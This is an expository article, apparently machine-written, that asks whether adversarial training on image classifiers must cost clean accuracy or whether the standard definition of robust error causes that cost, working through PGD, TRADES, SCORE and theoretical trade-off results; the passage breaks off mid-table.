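# Does Adversarial Robustness Have to Cost Accuracy, or Does the Definition of Robust Error Cause the Cost?

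## Adversarial training and the accuracy it costs

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when somebody slightly alters its inputs to cause a mistake. Researchers have studied it most in image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a network's correct answer into a wrong one. The main remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images. It partly works, but it usually makes the network less accurate on unaltered images. Some researchers hold that the data make this loss unavoidable. Others attribute it to how the field defines robustness, and think a better definition would remove much of the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

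### Classifiers and small perturbations

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and outputs one score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the figures below, holds 60,000 photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers.

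An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those numbers that gives a wrong class the highest score. Researchers define "small" with a perturbation set B(x), the set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for the image x. Usually B(x) contains every point within some distance epsilon of x, so it depends on how distance is measured. In the maximum norm (l-infinity), the distance between two images is the largest change in any single number. The usual bound on CIFAR-10 is epsilon = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of the 3,072 numbers by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range.

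The Euclidean norm (l2) instead limits the combined size of the changes to all the numbers. The usual bound is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Within that bound, an attacker can change every number by about 2.3 levels, or change a single number by about 127 levels and leave the rest as they were.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that researchers choose these thresholds so that the true label should stay the same throughout B(x). For example, an image of a frog should still show a frog if every colour value is shifted by eight levels. Much of the dispute over definitions depends on this assumption about images.

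### One step of adversarial training

In ordinary training, the network processes an image, and a loss function measures how bad the output was. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, so it is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats.

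Adversarial training puts an attack in front of this routine. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as two nested problems. The inner one is to find the point in B(x) where the loss is highest. The outer one is to find weights that make this highest loss small, on average over the data. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in B(x) and repeats the update

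$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every number moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves any number that has left the allowed range back into it.

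On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues altered each image in seven steps of two levels each, keeping every colour value within eight levels of the original. A value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the loss keeps rising with it, the steps take it to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there while other values keep changing. After the seventh step, the program computes the loss on the altered image, still with the original label, and updates the weights to lower that loss. It then discards the altered image and builds a new one the next time the same photograph comes up. Each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations, so the method takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

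Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, implies that updating on a single point in B(x) lowers the worst-case loss over all of B(x) if the loss is smooth and the point is the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. One run therefore probably gets close to the highest loss that a gradient-based attack can reach. The loss on altered training images also fell steadily during training.

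### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and clean error is the share it misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in B(x). Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size, so researchers measure accuracy against a particular attack instead. Another attack might find errors that this one missed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For example, one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

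Weak attacks therefore make weak defences look good, and for some years researchers published many defences that later attacks broke. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons PGD itself can fail, a badly chosen fixed step size and the use of cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the top probability so close to one that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD then has no direction to step in.

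Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision, and the fourth uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

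Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, on AutoAttack. It lists each model's clean accuracy alongside its robust accuracy under perturbations of at most 8/255 in the maximum norm for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The leaderboard excludes models that tend to defeat gradient-based attacks without being more robust, such as those that make random choices while classifying.

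### The size of the cost

In slides for their 2022 conference paper, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues summarized results from the preceding years. Standard training gave about 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave about 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. With standard training, the model reached 96.26% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial training of all its weights gave 85.04% clean accuracy and 41.16% under AutoAttack. An eleven-point loss is not inevitable, since the top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, with 300 million synthetic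 training images.

Comparing a single pair of models can mislead, since networks and training recipes differ. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with standard models. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate than a standard model of the same or a similar architecture, and 12.01 points less accurate than the best standard model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the matched gap was 17.47 points. These averages are rough because more than half of the architecture matches are to a related network, and the baselines are published figures, not results from retraining under common conditions. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 also used extra training data, which probably makes the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. Still, the direction of the gap is hardly in doubt, because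 no robust model in any of Bunzel's four comparisons beat its matched baseline by more than 0.40 points.

The loss of accuracy also grows with the size of the perturbation set. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 against maximum-norm attacks of different strengths. With standard training, its clean accuracy was 92.20%.

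| Epsilon | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

An adversarially trained network is never trained on unaltered photographs, but this explains at most part of its loss of clean accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of every training batch unaltered, clean accuracy at 8/255 rose to 84.72%, still well short of 92.20%, and robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, mild adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy, which was 99.36% with it, at a bound of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99.31% without. The loss therefore depends on the images as well as on the method.

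### The effect of training-set size

Before these results, many people thought adversarial training should improve clean accuracy. Data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of the training images, helps a network by showing it which changes don't matter. Adversarial training could seem like an extreme form of this, since it always adds the copy that most confuses the network.

Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea by training standard and adversarially trained networks on increasingly large training sets from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. When the training sets were small, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and eventually the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images than the standard ones.

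Their account of how a classifier uses weak evidence can explain both halves of this result. In a small training set, many faint patterns in the pixels match the labels only by chance, and a standard network will learn some of them. Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on patterns that a small perturbation can overturn, so it helps protect against these chance matches. In a large training set, more of the faint patterns that remain are useful for classifying new images, and adversarial training discourages those as well.

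At first sight, the experiment suggests that a shortage of data doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, because the loss appears as data become plentiful. Anyone who thinks robust learning simply needs more data than standard learning would reply that this reading is too strong.

The curves stop at the full dataset, and data that is ample for clean accuracy may still be too little for robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) analysed a setting in which robust learning needs far more samples than standard learning, but unlimited data would yield a classifier that is both robust and accurate.

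### Four possible causes

The drop in accuracy has been observed with specific networks, training data and scoring methods. Any of the three could cause it.

- The definition of the error. The standard robust error scores a model at every point of B(x) against the correct output at x. If the correct output changes within B(x), even slightly, a model that tracks the change gets a penalty for it. Pang and colleagues trace the trade-off to this requirement, which they call local invariance and describe as "an overcorrection towards smoothness".
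- The data distribution. The most accurate way to classify the images may depend on patterns so faint that an attacker can reverse them within B(x). Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which this provably happens.
- Limited data. A classifier that is both robust and accurate may exist, and the network may be able to represent it, while 50,000 photographs are too few to find it.
- Limited models. Such a classifier may exist but be too complicated for the network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks under adversarial training gave up clean accuracy, and that some ended up predicting one class for every image. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes a general version of this view to Nakkiran, who proposed that the loss of accuracy comes from an insufficiently complex class of models.

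The causes can act together, and a single comparison seldom separates them. Mądry and colleagues' wide network fell from 95.2% to 87.3% clean accuracy at 8/255, a loss of 7.9 points, while the narrower network of Tsipras and colleagues lost 12.6 points. The wider network's smaller loss fits the limited-models explanation, but the two figures come from separate experiments, and other causes could still account for much of the 7.9-point loss.

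### Two meanings of "inherent"

Many papers call the trade-off inherent, in one of two senses. In the strong sense, the trade-off holds for any classifier on a given distribution, so no amount of data or computing power would remove it. This includes the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable class at every input and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. In the weak sense, the trade-off holds for the classifiers that people can train with the data, networks and methods they have.

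Tsipras and colleagues use the strong sense for their constructed distribution, where they attribute the trade-off to the distribution itself and rule out a shortage of samples as the cause. They are more careful about real photographs, saying only that the same effect may explain the observed drop in accuracy. One objection is that people seem to classify photographs both accurately and robustly, which would show that such a classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines exploit brittle patterns that people ignore.

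Bunzel's 186 models can support only the weak sense, since they are all models that people have been able to train. Support for the strong sense can come from a theorem, but only for the distributions it covers and the definition of robust error it assumes, so a trade-off that holds for every possible classifier under one definition may disappear under another.

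## What the standard robust error asks of a model

Most work on adversarial training, on both sides of the debate, uses the robust error that Mądry and colleagues proposed, which scores the model's prediction at the worst point in B(x) against the correct answer for x. An older definition, which Pang and colleagues trace to Szegedy and colleagues, measures robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Finding that perturbation takes a lot of computation, so people who build defences seldom use this definition.

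Mądry and colleagues' version is attractive because it provides a guarantee. If the loss is small at the worst point in B(x), it is small at every other point too, so no attack within B(x) can succeed.

### The cross-entropy form and the KL form

Let p(y|x) be the true probability that an input x has the label y, and q(y|x) the probability that the model gives to that label. A blurred photograph, for example, might show a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. Mądry and colleagues' robust error, with cross-entropy as the loss, is

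$$R_{\mathrm{CE}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} -\log q(y \mid x')\Big].$$

The attacker sees an input and its label, picks the x' in B(x) with the highest loss, and the error is the average of those losses. Pang and colleagues use a version that compares whole distributions by their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

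The KL divergence is the average extra cross-entropy loss from predicting Q when the labels follow P. Suppose one of two classes has a true probability of 0.9 and a model gives it 0.6. The model's average loss is 0.551. Predicting the correct 0.9 would still give an average loss of 0.325, because the labels are random. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.226 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It is zero only when P and Q are equal. It isn't symmetric, and swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.311 nats.

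With this measure, the robust error becomes

$$R_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big].$$

In the cross-entropy form, the attacker sees the label before choosing x', so it can choose one point if a photograph is labeled cat and another if the same photograph is labeled dog. In the KL form, the attacker must choose a single x' for the whole distribution of labels. The cross-entropy form is therefore at least as large as the KL form plus the unavoidable loss from random labels, which doesn't depend on the model. The two quantities are equal if every input has only one possible label, or if the model's output is constant within each B(x).

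Pang and colleagues treat the two forms as one objective, arguing that gradient-based training would update the weights in the same direction under either. The argument is loose because it holds only if the same x' is the worst choice for every label. This matters little for what follows, since both forms have the same minimiser in the worked example below.

### Clean error plus boundary error

Neither form is what a leaderboard reports. Robust accuracy comes from the 0-1 form, which counts an image as an error if any point in B(x) gets the wrong class:

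$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x') \neq y\}\Big].$$

Here ŷ(x') is the class the model predicts at x', and the indicator **1** equals one when the prediction is wrong and zero otherwise. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split this quantity in two. Take any image that counts towards it. If the model gets x itself wrong, the image also counts towards the clean error. If the model gets x right, some other point in B(x) must get a different class, so the model's decision boundary runs through B(x). Zhang and colleagues call the share of such images the boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, and every clean error is also a robust error because x lies in its own perturbation set. Hence

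$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{clean}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}.$$

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had a robust error of 54.2% against twenty steps of PGD, made up of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error. Robust error splits this way for every classifier and every distribution, so the split doesn't show that lowering one part must raise the other. It does allow training to weight the two parts separately.

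A count of errors has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both parts with smooth upper bounds. With two classes, let the model output a single score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. If x and x' fall on opposite sides of the boundary, the product f(x)f(x') is negative. A loss that is at least one for negative products, averaged over the worst x' for each image, can't be smaller than the boundary error. The version for many classes, TRADES, is usually written as

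$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x) + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The opening term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The penalty, weighted by β, is the largest change in the model's own output within B(x). It doesn't involve the label, so it can also use unlabelled photographs. The attack has to start from a slightly shifted copy of x, because at x itself the penalty is zero and so is its gradient.

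Zhang and colleagues trained networks with ten values of β, which they write as 1/λ. The CIFAR-10 runs used a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and a bound of 0.031, or about 8/255. The MNIST bound was 0.1. They measured all the robust figures with PGD.

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
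| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only six more points and lowered clean accuracy by another five. The trade-off isn't fixed, however. With a wide network and β = 1, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, both higher than the 87.30% and 47.04% that Zhang and colleagues list for Mądry and colleagues' method.

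In the table, clean accuracy falls as the penalty on output changes gets heavier. Zhang and colleagues read this as confirming their theory of a trade-off, but a shortage of data or a network that is too small could produce the same pattern.

### Where local invariance enters

The KL form of the robust error compares the model's distribution at x' with the true distribution at x, rather than with the true distribution at x'. To bring the error to zero, the model must output p(·|x) at every point of B(x), which means it must be locally invariant.

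A point x' in B(x) may itself be a possible input. A model with zero robust error must then output p(·|x) at x', because x' is in B(x), and also p(·|x'), because x' can occur unperturbed. No model can do both if the true probabilities differ at all between x and x'.

Conversely, if the true probabilities never change within B(x), a model that outputs them has zero robust error and the highest possible clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, prove a version of this for predicting a number with squared loss. When the correct function is constant on each perturbation set, standard and adversarial training have the same best solution, given unlimited data. They think imperceptible changes to photographs normally leave the correct output unchanged, so they look for the cause of the accuracy loss in the amount of data.

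TRADES relaxes the requirement somewhat, since it compares the model's output at x' with its own output at x and lets the two differ when β is small. But it still pushes the model toward low standard robust error. Pang and colleagues prove that if a true distance replaces the KL divergence and β is at least 1, the TRADES objective lies between the standard robust error and (1 + 2β) times that error, so neither can reach zero unless the other does.

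### A two-point example

Suppose there are only two possible inputs, a and b, which are equally likely and lie in each other's perturbation sets. There are two classes, and the true probability of class 1 is 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b.

A model that outputs exactly these probabilities has an average robust error of about 0.269 nats. When the input is a, the attacker can move it to b, where the model outputs 0.6. The robust error scores this against 0.9, the correct probability at a, which gives 0.226 nats. When the input is b, the attacker can move it to a, where the model outputs 0.9. Scoring this against 0.6, the correct probability at b, gives 0.311 nats.

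The attacker can use a for both inputs, so if the model outputs probability q at a, the robust error is at least the average of KL(0.9‖q) and KL(0.6‖q), where each distribution is written as its probability for class 1. That average is lowest when q is 0.75, the mean of the two true probabilities. The same reasoning applies at b, so the model with the lowest robust error outputs 0.75 at both points. Its errors are 0.072 nats at a and 0.054 at b, or about 0.063 on average.

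The true probabilities thus have more than four times the robust error of a model that is wrong at both points. Pang and colleagues call this a paradox because the true distribution isn't optimally robust with respect to itself. To fix this, they propose the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which compares the model's output at x' with the true distribution at x' instead.

TRADES produces a milder distortion. In this example, its minimiser outputs about 0.785 at a and 0.725 at b when β = 1. When β = 6, a common setting, it outputs about 0.757 at a and 0.745 at b.

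None of this affects clean accuracy. The model predicts class 1, the more probable class, at both points and is right 75% of the time, the most any classifier can achieve. The 0-1 form doesn't penalize the true probabilities either. The predicted class never changes, so the robust error equals the clean error of 25%.

If the true probability at b is 0.3 instead, the minimiser outputs the new mean, 0.6, at both points.

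| True probability at b | Model | Output at a | Output at b | Robust error (nats) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | True probabilities | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.269 | 75% |
| 0.6 | Minimiser | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 75% |
| 0.3 | True probabilities | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.913 | 80% |
| 0.3 | Minimiser | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.205 | 60% |

A model with the true probabilities now predicts class 1 at a, where it is right 90% of the time, and class 2 at b, where it is right 70% of the time. The model that minimises the standard robust error predicts class 1 everywhere, so it is right only 30% of the time at b, and clean accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

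This time the 0-1 form favours the less accurate model too. The attacker can overturn every correct prediction of the Bayes-optimal classifier by swapping a and b, so the classifier has 100% robust error (20% clean error plus 80% boundary error). Always predicting class 1 gives 40% robust error, all of it clean error. Scoring x' against the label of x is therefore enough to cause the conflict, and changing the loss function wouldn't help.

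Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, analyse the extreme case, where two neighbouring points have different labels and each label is certain. An ordinary classifier could be right every time, but adversarial training leads to an error equal to the probability of the rarer point. If the points occur 70% and 30% of the time, the error is 30%. Filling half of each training batch with unaltered examples doesn't change this result.

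In the two-point example, invariance distorts the probabilities whenever they differ between a and b, but it reduces accuracy only when the more probable class differs. Pang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider it reasonable to require that the hard label stay the same throughout B(x), but they object that the usual losses require the whole distribution to stay the same.

That leaves a gap in the case against the standard definition. Pang and colleagues assume that hard labels don't change within B(x), and under that assumption the example shows distorted probabilities but no loss of accuracy. If distributions share a most probable class, their mean has the same most probable class, so a model free to output anything at each point needn't lose accuracy.

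A real network doesn't have that freedom, because it fits 50,000 photographs with one set of weights. Training it towards flattened probabilities could well make it misclassify some images, particularly those whose top two classes are close in probability. But the definition would then contribute to the loss of accuracy only in combination with limited data or limited models.

### Evidence of over-smoothing

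If local invariance distorts real networks as it does the two-point model, their outputs should be flatter around each image than the true probabilities are. Pang and colleagues call this over-smoothing. They demonstrate it with two classes, inputs that are single numbers, and a perturbation set that reaches one unit either way. They trained a small network on 60,000 examples by minimising the standard robust error, and its outputs settled away from the true probability curve, but the same network trained on SCORE came close to it. Data was plentiful and the network could evidently represent the curve, so the objective must account for most of the difference. However, Pang and colleagues chose a curve that varies within the perturbation set, and nobody knows how much the true probabilities for a photograph vary within eight colour levels. CIFAR-10 has only one label per photograph, so it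 can't supply the true curve for comparison.

For trained image classifiers, Pang and colleagues cite two other papers, and neither settles the matter. Stutz and colleagues plotted a network's confidence along the direction of an adversarial example. After adversarial training, confidence in the correct class stayed high up to the edge of B(x), as local invariance requires, and adversarial examples appeared just beyond it. They also blended an image of a handwritten 2 step by step into a 7, and the adversarially trained network remained highly confident throughout, even on blends that look like neither digit. Both plots are illustrations on a few inputs, not measurements over a dataset. They also differ slightly from the two-point example, where the best model became less confident at a. Because the network stays highly confident throughout the blend, its prediction must switch from 2 to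 7 abruptly rather than smoothly.

The other paper that Pang and colleagues cite is *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. Robust overfitting means that robust accuracy on test images tends to decline when adversarial training goes on too long. Chen and colleagues try to reduce it by adding smoothing during training, for example by having the network learn from the softer outputs of another network. This suggests that they think adversarially trained networks are not smooth enough, at least in some respects.

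Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, also blame robust overfitting on overconfident training targets, since adversarial training gives the correct class a probability of one at every perturbed point. They find that more robust models tend to have smoother and well-calibrated outputs, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But a well-calibrated model can still be over-smoothed. The model that outputs 0.75 at both a and b is wrong about each point, but it is perfectly calibrated because class 1 occurs 75% of the time across the two.

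Another explanation for the loss of accuracy, which Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust Alignment* as widely accepted, is that adversarial training keeps predictions consistent around every training image and so produces a more complex decision boundary, which works less well on new images. This explanation and over-smoothing can both be true, because over-smoothing concerns the outputs inside each perturbation set, while complexity concerns the shape of the boundary between the sets. In a simple example from Raghunathan and colleagues, the correct values at the whole numbers lie on a straight line. Requiring the function to be flat around each whole number turns the line into a staircase, which is smoother at every step but harder to learn.

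Wang and colleagues also separate consistency of prediction from consistency of perception, their term for the network's internal representation of the image. They argue that robustness needs only the predicted class to stay the same, so training should let the representation change with the perturbation. Pang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between hard labels and distributions, but Wang and colleagues apply theirs to the network's hidden layers.

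Flat outputs don't guarantee smoothness in other respects, either. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) examines saliency maps, which researchers compute from a network's gradients to show which pixels most influence its decision. Adversarial training made these maps sparser and more stable when random noise was added to the image, but they could still fluctuate while the network's scores barely moved and the predicted class stayed the same.

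## Data distributions on which robustness must cost accuracy

In the two-point example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the more probable class changed within B(x), and the classifier with the lowest robust error was less accurate than the Bayes-optimal one. Several papers construct data distributions with conflicts like this and prove that no classifier can have both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy on them, whatever the size of its network or training set. All of these papers use the 0-1 form of the standard robust error.

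### Labels that alternate along a line

Zhang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in their TRADES paper. The input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive over consecutive intervals of length epsilon. If epsilon is 0.1, the label is negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on through ten intervals.

Each point has only one possible label, so the Bayes-optimal classifier has no clean error. Its robust error is 100%, because an attacker who can move any input by 0.1 can always reach an interval with the other label. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

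Zhang and colleagues list 50% as the lowest possible robust error, and pairing the points confirms it. Each point x in a negative interval has a partner, x + 0.1, in the positive interval to its right, and the attacker can move either one to their midpoint. Whatever the classifier predicts at the midpoint is wrong for one of the two, so at least half of all points count as errors. The figures are exact only if the intervals form complete pairs, as they do here. If epsilon is 0.3, the last positive interval is cut short, and always predicting "positive" is wrong 60% of the time.

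Whether robustness conflicts with accuracy depends on how far the attacker can move an input. If the intervals are still 0.1 wide but the attacker can move an input by only 0.01, the Bayes-optimal classifier fails only within 0.01 of one of the nine boundaries, which is 18% of the line. Pairing points 0.02 apart across each boundary shows that no classifier has lower robust error, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. The trade-off starts when epsilon exceeds 0.025, a quarter of an interval's width, because misclassifying a whole interval then adds less robust error than keeping its two boundaries.

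With these ten intervals, the trade-off therefore occurs only if the correct label changes within B(x) for more than 45% of inputs. The example is weak evidence about photographs, because researchers choose the thresholds for photographs so that the correct label shouldn't change.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed is closer to how a classifier might use an image, because it spreads the evidence over many inputs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

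$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The strong feature, x₁, matches the label with probability p. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with variance one and mean η for one class and −η for the other.

With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean of 0.1 is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

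Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 0.2. For an input with label +1, the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each weak feature. Their mean falls from 0.1 to −0.1, which is what it would be for an input with label −1. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is still right 95% of the time, since a change of 0.2 can't turn +1 into a negative number. Weaker attacks give intermediate results:

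| Epsilon | Average of the weak features | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 93.32% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 50.00% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 6.68% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 0.13% | 95% |

The Bayes-optimal classifier uses both kinds of evidence. It reaches 99.95% clean accuracy, but its accuracy falls to about 0.6% when the attacker shifts the weak features by 0.2.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that some such cost is unavoidable. Their Theorem 2.1 holds for every classifier, provided that epsilon is at least 2η:

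$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. One with at least 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

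The proof turns on what a classifier does when the two kinds of evidence disagree. Let u be the probability that it follows the strong feature when the weak features come from the other class's distribution. Let v be the probability that it predicts against both when they agree. Without an attack, they disagree with probability 1 − p, and the weak features are then right. The clean error is therefore

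$$p\,v + (1-p)\,u.$$

The attack reverses the weak features, so the two kinds of evidence now disagree with probability p, and the strong feature is right when they do. With probability 1 − p they agree on the wrong class. Accuracy under this attack is therefore

$$p\,u + (1-p)\,v.$$

Since p is at least one half, this can't exceed p/(1 − p) times the clean error, and the theorem follows. With p = 0.95, following the strong feature in one more percent of disagreements raises robust accuracy by 0.95 points and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. The gain is 19 times the loss, but a classifier can lose very little clean accuracy if it is to stay nearly perfect on clean data.

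More data wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even for a classifier designed with exact knowledge of the distribution. After the attack, an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature has the same distribution as an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. No classifier can tell these two inputs apart, even though they need opposite answers.

Theorem 2.1 is not restricted to linear classifiers, although *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* describes it as a result about them. A second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues does concern linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. It shows that standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy if η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Adversarial training leads the classifier to ignore the weak features, so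 both accuracies equal p. It ignores them because each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average score for the correct class but lets the attacker subtract epsilon. Once epsilon exceeds η, that weight lowers the average score under attack.

The perturbation can be small compared with the features. The averaging classifier exceeds 99% clean accuracy when η is about 3/√d, so the perturbation needed to defeat it shrinks as the number of weak features grows. With 90,000 weak features, η can be 0.01 and ε 0.02. This scaling is the most plausible link to photographs, which have thousands of pixels.

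The theorem also requires p to be below one. If the strong feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. The theorem depends on the standard definition of robust error too, which keeps the original label even when nearly all the evidence in an attacked input favours the other class. A definition that lets the correct label change with the input would score the same prediction differently.

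### Gaussian classes and class imbalance

The strong feature is artificial, since it takes only two values and the attacker can't change its sign. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies a more conventional case. Inputs from class +1 follow a normal distribution centred at μ, and inputs from class −1 follow one centred at −μ, both with variance one in every direction. A share π of the inputs belongs to class +1.

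For an attacker limited by the Euclidean norm, they derive a classifier with the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can have. If epsilon is less than the length of μ, it is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left( x^\top \mu \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \right).$$

When epsilon is zero, the optimal robust classifier is the Bayes-optimal classifier. Both have a flat boundary at right angles to μ, so a more flexible model such as a neural network has no advantage. The proof uses a known property of normal distributions: among regions of equal probability, one with a flat boundary gains the least probability when it expands by epsilon in every direction. An attacker therefore gains least against a flat boundary, where the attack has the same effect as moving each class mean closer to the other by epsilon.

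If the two classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the boundary stays at the midpoint for any epsilon. With μ of length 1 and epsilon 0.5, the classifier has 84.1% clean and 69.1% robust accuracy. No other classifier does better on either measure, so the 15-point gap isn't a trade-off.

The situation changes if one class is rarer. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with the same μ and epsilon, but with only 20% of inputs in class +1. Their formulas give the following accuracies:

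| Classifier | Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
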